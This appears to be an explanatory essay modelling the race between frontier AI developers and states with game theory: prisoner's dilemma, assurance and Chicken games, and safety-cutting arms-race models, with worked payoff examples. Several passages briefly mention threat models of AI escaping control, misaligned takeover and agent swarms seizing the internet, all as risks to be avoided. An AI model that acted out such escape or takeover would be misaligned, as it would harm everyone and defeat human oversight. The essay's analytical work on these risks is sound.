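# Rivalry and shared catastrophic thresholds as models of frontier AI competition

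## How payoffs decide whether rivals can cooperate

A small number of companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and several Chinese companies compete with them. Governments treat a lead in AI as a national interest, so a developer in this competition can be a company or a state. A developer that finishes ahead of its rivals gains a prize. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, lists influence over standards, access to new markets, strategic leverage and military advantage among the gains.

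Developing at full speed also risks shared catastrophes, which harm every developer, whoever causes them. Abraham and colleagues mention AI that escapes human control, AI that helps non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, and instability between great powers that ends in conflict. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, gave a more immediate example in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

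The developers are therefore rivals with one large interest in common. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) write in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that acting on this interest is hard because each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. They add that rivals who want to avoid the same bad outcome can also end up restraining themselves. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to work out when each happens.

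### Four payoffs and four games

The simplest model has two developers. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between racing (developing at full speed) and restraint (slowing down to lower the risk). The real competition has more than two players, but in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) defend the two-player model for states, arguing that very few actors control the necessary computing infrastructure and talent.

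Four payoffs describe the game from one developer's side. The letters are the usual ones in game theory.

| Own choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | R, the reward | S, the sucker's payoff |
| Racing | T, the temptation | P, the punishment |

A choice is dominant if it pays better than the alternative whatever the rival does. Racing is dominant when T is greater than R and P is greater than S, and restraint is dominant when both inequalities are reversed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if R is at least as large as T, and mutual racing is one if P is at least as large as S. Even when mutual racing is an equilibrium, both developers would gain from an agreement to restrain if R is greater than P.

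Four orderings matter most for AI. The table leaves aside strategies in which a player chooses at random.

| Game | Ordering | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Both race |
| Assurance game | R > T > P > S | Both restrain, or both race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | One races and the other restrains |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Both race |

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), in early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story, in which a prosecutor separately tempts two prisoners to confess. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. Flood and Dresher seem to have valued the game as a counterexample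 to the view that a game's Nash equilibria are its natural solutions.

The assurance game is also called the stag hunt or the trust dilemma. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) retells its story for students of international relations. Hunters surround a stag that they can catch only together, and any of them can leave to chase a passing rabbit. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, but a hunter who stays while another leaves eats nothing, so each will stay only if he believes that the rest will. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road. Each wants the other to swerve, and a collision is the worst result for both. In an AI race with this structure, one developer would press on because it expects the other to give way.

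In deadlock, both players prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. Oye's example was a United States and a Soviet Union that both preferred an arms race to arms control. He advised anyone who observes a conflict to consider deadlock before asking why the parties failed to realise a common interest.

The advice applies to AI. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a laboratory game with single-round payoffs of T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. Each round is a deadlock, because two careless players earn more than two careful ones. But careless players also build up a risk of losing their earnings. Over the whole race, two careful players can expect 59 points each, and two careless players can expect 68(1 − p) each, where p is the probability of that loss. Once p passes about 13 per cent, the careless pair does worse and the deadlock becomes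 a social dilemma.

A single competition may contain several games at once. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI safety scenarios, matches capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt.

Changing the payoffs can change the game. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, found cooperation more likely when each side gains little by exploiting its rival, loses little by being exploited, gains a lot from mutual cooperation and loses a lot from mutual conflict. In the letters above, T and P should be low, and R and S high. A shared catastrophe lowers T and P, which helps, but it also lowers S, because a developer that restrains itself alone still suffers if its rival causes a disaster. Which effect is larger depends on the sizes of the payoffs.

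### A worked example

Two developers compete for a prize worth 1. A developer that races alone is certain to win it, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance. A catastrophe wipes out the prize, and each developer also loses L. L is measured in units of the prize, so at L = 4 a catastrophe is four times as bad for a developer as winning is good. The probability of catastrophe is 0 if both restrain, 0.15 if one races and 0.20 if both race.

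Roussel and colleagues also assume a 15 per cent risk for a state that races. They base it on surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters on this scale. These answers concern advanced AI in general and do not isolate the effect of racing, so the 15 per cent figure is reasonable only as an illustration.

Each payoff is the chance of winning safely minus the expected loss:

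- R = 0.5
- T = 0.85 − 0.15L
- P = 0.80 × 0.5 − 0.20L = 0.4 − 0.2L
- S = −0.15L

Three values of L give three different games.

| L | T | R | P | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.15 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.40 | −0.60 | Assurance game |
| 10 | −0.65 | 0.50 | −1.60 | −1.50 | Restraint is dominant |

When L = 1, the loss from a catastrophe equals the value of the prize, but both developers still race. A developer facing a restrained rival gets 0.70 by racing and 0.50 by restraint. Facing a racing rival, it gets 0.20 by racing and −0.15 by restraint. Racing is therefore better whatever the rival does, and each developer ends up with 0.20, when each would have had 0.50 if both had shown restraint.

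At L = 4, a developer that races alone gets only 0.25, so restraint is now the best reply to restraint. Racing is still the best reply to racing, because restraint would yield −0.60 instead of −0.40. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the developers expect of each other. At L = 10, restraint is better whatever the rival does. Oye uses the term "harmony" for a situation in which nobody gains by defecting, and a developer in that situation can slow down without any promise from its rival.

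R exceeds T once L passes 7/3 (about 2.33), and S exceeds P once L passes 8. Between those two values of L, the game is an assurance game. It is never Deadlock, because R is greater than P even when L is zero.

The two points are far apart because restraint reduces risk three times as much when the rival is also restrained, and it sacrifices slightly less of the expected prize. If the rival is restrained, a developer that gives up racing lowers its expected prize from 0.85 to 0.50 and cuts the risk of catastrophe from 0.15 to zero, which is worth doing if L exceeds 0.35/0.15. If the rival is racing, the developer gives up 0.40 of its expected prize and cuts the risk only from 0.20 to 0.15, which is worth doing if L exceeds 0.40/0.05.

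### When restraint removes no risk

Now suppose that one racer is as dangerous as two, and set both racing probabilities to 0.20. R stays at 0.5, and the other payoffs become T = 0.8 − 0.2L, P = 0.4 − 0.2L and S = −0.2L. The loss enters P and S in the same way, so it drops out when one is subtracted from the other:

P − S = (0.4 − 0.2L) − (−0.2L) = 0.4

A developer that expects its rival to race gains 0.4 by racing too, whatever the value of L. Its payoff is −1.6 instead of −2.0 at L = 10, and −199.6 instead of −200 at L = 1,000. The size of the catastrophe affects a developer's choice only to the extent that its own restraint lowers the risk, and restraint doesn't lower the risk when the rival races. Mutual racing is therefore an equilibrium at every L. Once L passes 1.5, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium, which makes this an assurance game, but restraint never becomes dominant.

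Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, illustrates this case with two tenants who both like candles and share a duplex that may be made of extremely flammable material. If it is, one lit candle will burn down the whole house. Neither tenant would light a candle if he lived there alone, but once his neighbour has lit one, he is no safer for holding back. Abraham and colleagues' model of two countries has the same feature. Both countries suffer a shared loss if either accelerates, so that loss doesn't affect the decision of a country whose rival is accelerating anyway.

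How much danger a second racer adds depends on facts about AI itself. If each project ran its own separate 15 per cent risk of disaster, the risk with two racers would be 1 − 0.85², or about 28 per cent. One developer's restraint would then cut the risk by nearly 13 percentage points even if its rival raced, and restraint would become dominant once L passed 2.83, compared with 8 in the worked example. If the danger instead comes from something common to all projects, such as nobody having methods that can control a sufficiently capable system, the second racer adds almost no risk. The worked example's figure of 0.20 for two racers falls between these two cases.

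Conitzer also expects the truth to lie between the extremes. In his game, players decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own better successor. Each player gains 1 by starting, and every project does expected damage r to both players. If the damage from two projects is additive, r = 1/4 gives a deadlock, r = 3/4 a prisoner's dilemma, and r = 3/2 a game in which restraint is dominant. Additive damage never produces an assurance game, or stag hunt, because starting a project changes a player's own payoff by 1 − r whatever the other player does. If the damage is not additive, r = 3/2 gives a stag hunt.

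The game becomes Chicken when most of the danger comes from two developers racing at once. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.05 with one racer and remains 0.20 with two, then with L = 4 the payoffs are T = 0.75 for racing alone, R = 0.50 for mutual restraint, S = −0.20 for restraint while the other races, and P = −0.40 for mutual racing. Each developer now prefers to race if the other restrains, and to restrain if the other races.

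### Why the choice of model matters for policy

By July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow AI development. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) called the companies' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma". If that is right, a promise to slow down will not hold unless something changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing, because each party gains by breaking the promise even when it is sure that the other will comply. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race between states towards superintelligence is a trust dilemma, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma matrix that it finds behind the case for racing. In a trust dilemma each side wants to comply if the other does,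 but lacks good reason to believe that the other will. Abraham and colleagues accordingly emphasise verification, which lets a country show its rival that it is keeping to the slower course. People who agree about the technology can still take opposite sides in this dispute. Two advisers might accept every probability in the worked example and recommend different policies because one puts L at 1 and the other at 4. Where a second racer adds no risk, a developer that expects its rival to race has no reason to stop even if a government convinces it that the catastrophe would be ten times worse, but proof that the rival has stopped would give it a reason.

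## The arms-race model

In the games described so far, a developer either races or restrains itself. Developers can also give up safety a little at a time, for example by testing less before a release. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which every competitor chooses how much safety to give up. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute released the paper as a technical report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues both call it foundational.

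### Capability, safety and enmity

A number n of developers, which the paper calls teams, compete to build the first powerful AI. The race has four steps:

1. Chance gives each developer a capability k. Every value between 0 and μ is equally likely.
2. Each developer chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. Each developer's score is k − s, and the highest score wins.
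4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 0.5, the weakest possible developer can overtake the strongest by dropping its precautions. If μ is 10, dropping all precautions closes only a tenth of the gap between them.

A developer gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works safely, 1 − e if a rival's AI does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity, or how much a developer minds a rival's safe win. At e = 0 the developer doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

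### Equilibrium under three information conditions

Armstrong and colleagues first suppose that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. They think this is close to the position of AI researchers, who know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. All developers then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth se to it, so its expected gain is εse/μ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal at s = μ/(en), which is the equilibrium. If the formula gives more than 1, everyone chooses total safety.

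In the second condition, each developer knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A similar comparison gives s = k/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. Strong developers take more precautions than weak ones because they expect to win anyway.

In the third condition, every capability is public. Suppose the leader is Δ ahead of the second developer and chooses safety s. The second developer can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. These two amounts are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without prompting the second developer to try to overtake.

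Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the probability of disaster.

| Information | Winner's safety | Probability of disaster | Formula holds while |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) | μ < en |
| Private | k/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) | μ < en − e + 1 |
| Public | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) | μ < e |

For larger μ, some or all developers reach total safety. The probability of disaster is then zero with no information and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) with private information. With public information, it is the formula in the table plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ).

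### Two developers

For example, suppose two developers have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.6, with e = 1 and μ = 1.5. With no information, both choose s = 0.75, so the stronger one wins and the risk of disaster is 25 per cent. With private information, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, so the stronger one wins with s = 0.5 and the risk is 50 per cent. With public information, the leader knows its rival is only 0.4 behind and chooses s = 0.4, which raises the risk to 60 per cent.

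If the weaker developer's capability is 0.2 instead, the leader can choose s = 0.8 under public information without losing its lead, and the risk falls to 20 per cent. Under private information the risk stays at 50 per cent, because the leader doesn't know how far ahead it is. Knowing a rival's capability can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how close the rival is.

The next table gives the average risk over all possible capabilities, with μ still at 1.5.

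| Case | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two developers, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five developers, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Enmity raises the risk in every column because it makes beating the rival worth more. Extra developers raise it too, but for different reasons. With five developers and no information, each wins only a fifth of the time. A developer's own lack of precautions hurts it only when it wins, so it has less to lose by cutting them. With public information, adding developers usually puts the top two closer together.

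As an exception, adding developers can lower the risk under private information when capability matters a great deal. At μ = 10 and e = 1, the risk is 1.3 per cent with two developers and 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak developers take risks here, and they seldom win in a large field.

Ignorance is the safest condition in every case. Armstrong and colleagues call this an example of an information hazard, a harm that comes from true knowledge. Public information is slightly more dangerous than private information in the table at enmity e = 1, but slightly safer at e = 0.5.

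### When information makes a race safer

In *Racing to the Precipice* the highest score always wins, so two close rivals gain a lot from a small cut in safety. Research also involves luck, so *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the weaker of two states a chance of winning. A state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the race's decisiveness. A state with a lead of 0.4 wins 60 per cent of the time at m = 1 and 98 per cent at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

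Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive. In their simulation with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, the order switches at a decisiveness of m = 6. Below that value, a small cut in safety adds little to a state's chance of winning, and two states that know they are close both become much more careful. Under private information, states adjust more slowly, and a weak state that fears it is behind continues to take risks. Having no information is still never more dangerous than having private information.

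Emery-Xu and colleagues use the race for intercontinental missiles as a historical example of a dangerous secret. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal in the late 1950s, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965, the United States had built more than 1,000. The researchers use the launch of Sputnik to illustrate the opposite case, in which public knowledge of a close rival starts a race. Both examples fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, and the two races differed in many ways besides what each side knew.

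Armstrong and colleagues let only the winner's precautions affect the risk, as if everyone else stopped work when the first AI appeared. Emery-Xu and colleagues also tried a version in which the loser runs dangerous tests of its own. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so both take fewer, which makes the outlook worse. Frontier AI is closer to this version, since several developers train and release powerful systems at about the same time.

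### How bad a disaster is compared with losing

The high risks in the two-developer case depend on an enmity (e) of 1, at which a disaster is no worse than losing to a rival. A developer that expects to lose is therefore no worse off if a gamble ends in disaster. Armstrong and colleagues set aside enmity above 1, at which a developer would prefer a disaster to its rival's success.

When disaster is worse than losing, e is below 1. Roussel and colleagues give a state a payoff of 1 for a safe win, 1 − W for a rival's safe win and −C for a loss of control. On the earlier scale, where a win is 1 and a disaster is 0, these payoffs give e = W/(1 + C). If a state gets nothing from a rival's safe win (W = 1) and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as a win is good (C = 9), e is 0.1. With two developers and μ = 1.5, the risk of disaster then falls to 18 per cent under private information, 7 per cent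 under public information and zero under no information. Raising C has the same effect on developers' preferences as lowering e in the older model, although Roussel and colleagues present values of C above 1 as a departure from that model.

Enmity in this sense compares what a developer loses when its rival wins safely with what it loses in a disaster, and has little to do with hatred. Emery-Xu and colleagues say it can be high because two states are already bitter rivals, or because the technology would give the winner a great deal of power. They doubt that the United States would have taken the same risks with the atomic bomb if Britain had been its competitor. They also expect little corner-cutting in a race for a better fighter jet, even between enemies, because coming second would matter so little. They prove that expected safety never falls as the average damage from a disaster rises.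 *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) disputes the common intuition that the threat of a large enough catastrophe will deter a winner-take-all race.

### Two countries with a shared cost

Abraham and colleagues return to a two-strategy model, in which two countries each choose restraint (the baseline strategy) or racing (the accelerated one). Exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The country that develops AGI gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of developing it. If only one races, the restrained country develops it with probability x, which is below one half. If either country races, both lose c.

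Against a restrained rival, racing raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. That is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the price is c. Racing is therefore dominant, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

When the left side is smaller than c, Abraham and colleagues call the result a coordination game, and it has the structure of an assurance game. Racing remains the best reply to a racing rival at any value of c.

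Let A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.2. Before subtracting c, the advantage of racing is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. If c = 1, a country facing a restrained rival gets 7.8 by racing and 7 by restraint, so it races. If c = 3, it gets 5.8 by racing, so it prefers restraint as long as its rival is also restrained.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries invest round after round, with a probability p in each round that AGI does not arrive. Until it arrives, each country earns C per round if both hold back, and a country that races alone earns F. If each must choose one strategy and keep to it, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

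((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

With the numbers above and c = 1, C has to exceed F by 0.8 when p = 0.5, but by only about 0.09 when p = 0.9, because the final prize counts for less when the finish is distant. If faster development earns more along the way, however, F is larger than C, and restraint is harder to sustain than in the single-round game.

Countries can do better if they react to each other's choices. Each might hold back until the other races, then race in every round after that. This threat can sustain restraint when AGI is probably many rounds away and mutual restraint leaves both better off each round than mutual racing. It works only if each country can see what the other is doing.

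Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, gives the United States and China a more hostile option, sabotage. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in his single-round prisoner's dilemma the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. He then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the competition worse. Since repeated play helps in the other RAND model, repetition alone does not determine whether rivals will cooperate. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model once he includes accumulating dangers such as misuse, misalignment (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend), and the spread of the technology to others.

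Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect sabotage to be stabilising, because states have little reason to start a project aimed at dominance if they know their rivals would disable it. The threat has to be believable, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. They also find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless, although it might if it saw the rival's AI rapidly improving itself. *Against racing to AGI* adds that progress comes partly from better algorithms, which an attack on a data centre does not remove. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

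### Is winning decisive?

The case for expecting an arms race has three premises: finishing first brings a decisive advantage, nobody can enforce an agreement to slow down, and rivals can hide their progress. If all three are true, a state that slows down risks permanent defeat in return for a promise it can neither check nor enforce. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a version of this argument in which states value relative capability over absolute safety because domination by a rival is an immediate threat and misaligned AI is a future one. In this version, competition reduces alignment work to the minimum that states can get by with.

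The first premise matters most to the mathematics. It sets A − B in Abraham and colleagues' model, W in Roussel and colleagues' model, and much of e in *Racing to the Precipice*. Its defenders speak of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. They expect AGI to do most or all human work and speed up science, and the resulting economic lead to become a military one. AI that improves AI research could also turn a lead of a few months into a very large one. A state that believes this will worry even if its rival is only slightly ahead.

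*Against racing to AGI* questions whether a small lead would be enough to dominate a rival. A state with AI at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The laggard can also catch up by stealing the leader's model. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, on which only the highest level stops a determined and well-resourced state. A laggard can also copy a leading model by training on its answers, or sabotage the leader's project. Very rapid self-improvement might preserve the lead despite these obstacles, but it would also make the leading state more likely to lose control of its own AI, and with it the ability to dominate others.

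Some analysts fear that AI could remove a nuclear rival's ability to strike back, either by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by making an impenetrable missile defence possible. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone can settle this in advance, and compare the attempt to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. They also point out that fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if no such strike were possible.

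Doubt about the size of the advantage can be enough to change the game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which a side that races alone gets 4 and a side that holds back while its rival races gets 0. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. They then cut the payoff from mutual racing to 1 because of the added risk of catastrophe, and the lone racer's payoff to 3 because its lead may not be decisive. Racing alone now yields the same payoff as mutual restraint, so racing is no longer always the better choice. They warn that only the order of these numbers matters, and a slightly more optimistic view of winning would break the tie.

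Roussel and colleagues' formulas give the size of the effect for two equally capable states that both think superintelligence is very likely achievable, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from racing. If the winner takes everything (W = 1), restraint is the best reply to restraint once a loss of control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If W is 0.7, that threshold drops to about 0.8. A state can also lower W directly by making second place less dangerous. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to build up its resilience and its defences against AI-enabled attack, whoever reaches AGI first.

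### Can rivals enforce restraint, and can they hide?

No world government can punish a state for racing, so the second premise is largely true of states. Companies differ because the government of the country they work in can bind them all. But an agreement doesn't always need an outside enforcer. In the repeated game of Abraham and colleagues, the threat of a renewed race keeps the players to their agreement. *The IAEA Solution* describes another pact that can enforce itself, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. Emery-Xu and colleagues see a similar exchange in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states without nuclear weapons receive peaceful nuclear technology. Such a bargain gets harder as the rewards of being ahead grow. When those rewards are high, *The IAEA Solution* finds that rivals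 can avoid a race only for some sizes of the gap between them.

Progress in AI is easier to hide than a missile force. Rendall and colleagues observe that states can't count AI as they count planes and missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. The effect of this secrecy depends on whether developers have agreed to slow down. *Racing to the Precipice* models a race without an agreement, in which a developer that can't see that a rival is close has less reason to cut corners. Under an agreement, however, a rival that can hide its progress can also hide its cheating. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain pacing, which means keeping capabilities from advancing faster than safety work. Armstrong and colleagues had already conceded that secrecy can hinder trust and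 therefore agreements.

Parties to a safety agreement need to know whether their rivals are complying, but knowing how capable those rivals' systems are makes close rivals cut corners. An inspector could in principle confirm compliance without revealing capability. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a developer's computing power and test results are evidence of both.

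## The assurance model

Katzke and Futerman consider the case for a national project to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. They accept that case's two main assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that a state that believes both should want to avoid a race with its rivals.

### The two assumptions

The first assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman think this requires a sudden jump in capability, because rivals could match gradual progress or attack the project in time. The system would also have to stop a nuclear power from retaliating. A government can doubt all this and still race because it expects large but gradual gains from spreading AI through its economy and armed forces, and Katzke and Futerman's argument gives it no reason to slow down.

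The second assumption is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care most about their own survival. But many people with their own aims shape a state's policy. Roussel and colleagues give the example of an American governing party that needs to win the next presidential election and so favours short-term gains.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, draws the opposite conclusion from the same assumption. Katzke and Futerman are responding to his case for racing. He argues that governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that falling months behind could be permanent, and that they would be too tempted to break any treaty. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him at length.

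### Three dangers of a race

The first danger Katzke and Futerman describe is war. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has reason to attack the rival's data centres and chip factories before that happens. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. Better security doesn't solve the problem, because a rival that can no longer keep pace by stealing the leader's model has more reason to attack.

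The leader would be safe from attack only if its rivals didn't understand superintelligence, couldn't detect the project, or expected to win the race themselves. The first possibility contradicts the assumption that states are well informed. Katzke and Futerman think the second is unlikely because the data centres involved are so large, and the third means a close race with no time for safety.

However, an attack on a nuclear power might escalate. Katzke and Futerman concede that full nuclear retaliation would threaten the attacker about as much as losing the race. They cite a war game in which states that fell behind regularly turned to military force, but the players faced no real retaliation. A government will give little weight to the danger of attack if it doubts its rival would dare to launch one.

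The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive military advantage makes it both more likely and worse, but they don't estimate its probability. A system that could defeat every army would also threaten the state that built it, and a sudden jump in capability would leave little time to adapt control methods. This shows that the risk is higher than it would be with slower progress, but a government could accept the whole argument and still put the risk at 1 per cent.

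The third danger is that the few people who control the system could dominate their own country as well as its rivals. An American victory might then end the democracy that the project set out to defend. But the people who decide to race may expect to hold this power themselves, and an authoritarian government may not object to concentrating power. This danger could therefore restrain only one side, and the result would not be an assurance game.

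### When the dangers outweigh the prize

Katzke and Futerman say that a "non-negligible" probability of any of these outcomes is enough for both states to prefer that nobody builds superintelligence. That is not always enough, because the size of the risk matters. In the earlier example of two developers, a 15 per cent risk still gave a prisoner's dilemma when the loss from a catastrophe equalled the value of the prize.

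Katzke and Futerman give a similar case themselves. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too.

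*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* works out where the game changes. Let W be the value of winning, D the cost of a catastrophe and q the probability that a state loses control of the AI it builds. If nobody builds, both get zero. A state that builds alone expects (1 − q)W − qD, so it prefers to match a rival's restraint when

q > W/(W + D)

q has to exceed 50 per cent if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is 9 times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

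The essay replies to Hunter Ash, who had argued on social media that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent here because a state can't retaliate after a rival has secretly built a working superintelligence. He therefore thought restraint would make sense only if the risk of catastrophe were well above 50 per cent. The formula above doesn't include how bad defeat would be, so fear of defeat can't turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does affect how much trust a state needs before it restrains itself. Suppose q is 15 per cent and a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good. If defeat is as bad as winning is good, a state needs to be 63 per cent sure that its rival will show restraint. If defeat is as bad as a catastrophe, it needs to be 89 per cent sure.

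### Other costs of racing

*Against racing to AGI* offers reasons for restraint that depend less on a sudden jump in capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- Misaligned AI could take over.
- People in control of aligned AI could misuse it.
- A state could start a war to stop a rival's project.
- Many smaller disruptions could add up to a general collapse.
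- Competition could lead people to hand over power to AI step by step.

Supporters of racing usually rely on technical alignment research. Even complete success there would directly address only the first of these risks, and the winner would still face the others. But a state that slows down alone doesn't escape these risks if its rival continues. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that most of these risks are already present when the rival races, and they take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

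They also argue that racing weakens safety research. Much of this research consists of tests that show when a system has become too dangerous to develop further or release. Such tests are of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. Racing also gives researchers less time to study each system before a stronger one replaces it. If it doubles the speed of development, they have half as long.

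Supporters of racing reply that slower AI development would slow safety research too, because alignment research needs powerful systems, both to study and to do some of the work. Slowing down may reduce safety progress per year, but the risk depends on how safe systems are at each level of capability, and a developer that moves at half the speed has twice as long to work with each system. Laws and international agreements also take time, and better AI can speed them up only to a limited extent.

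Finally, a state that races may cause the race it fears. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in July 2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers let anyone download many leading models. By contrast, Abraham and colleagues opened a 2025 report by stating that technology companies around the world were already racing to develop AGI. If the report is right, a developer that slows down has to persuade its rivals to stop racing, which is harder than not provoking them to start.

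Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum end with an assurance game. Racing alone and mutual restraint were earlier tied at 3, but they raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5 because cooperation has benefits of its own, such as joint safety research and less risk of war. The payoffs only rank the outcomes, so we can tell from them which game is being played but not how much trust cooperation requires.

### How much trust restraint needs

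Let p be the probability that the rival restrains itself. Restraint then has an expected payoff of pR + (1 − p)S, and racing has one of pT + (1 − p)P. In an assurance game, restraint is better when p is above

p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

R − T is what a developer gains from restraint if its rival also restrains, and P − S is what it loses from restraint if its rival races. In the earlier two-developer example, L is the loss from a catastrophe, measured in units of the prize.

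| L | R − T | P − S | p* | Confidence needed in each of five rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.025 | 0.275 | 0.92 | 98% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 85% |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 69% |

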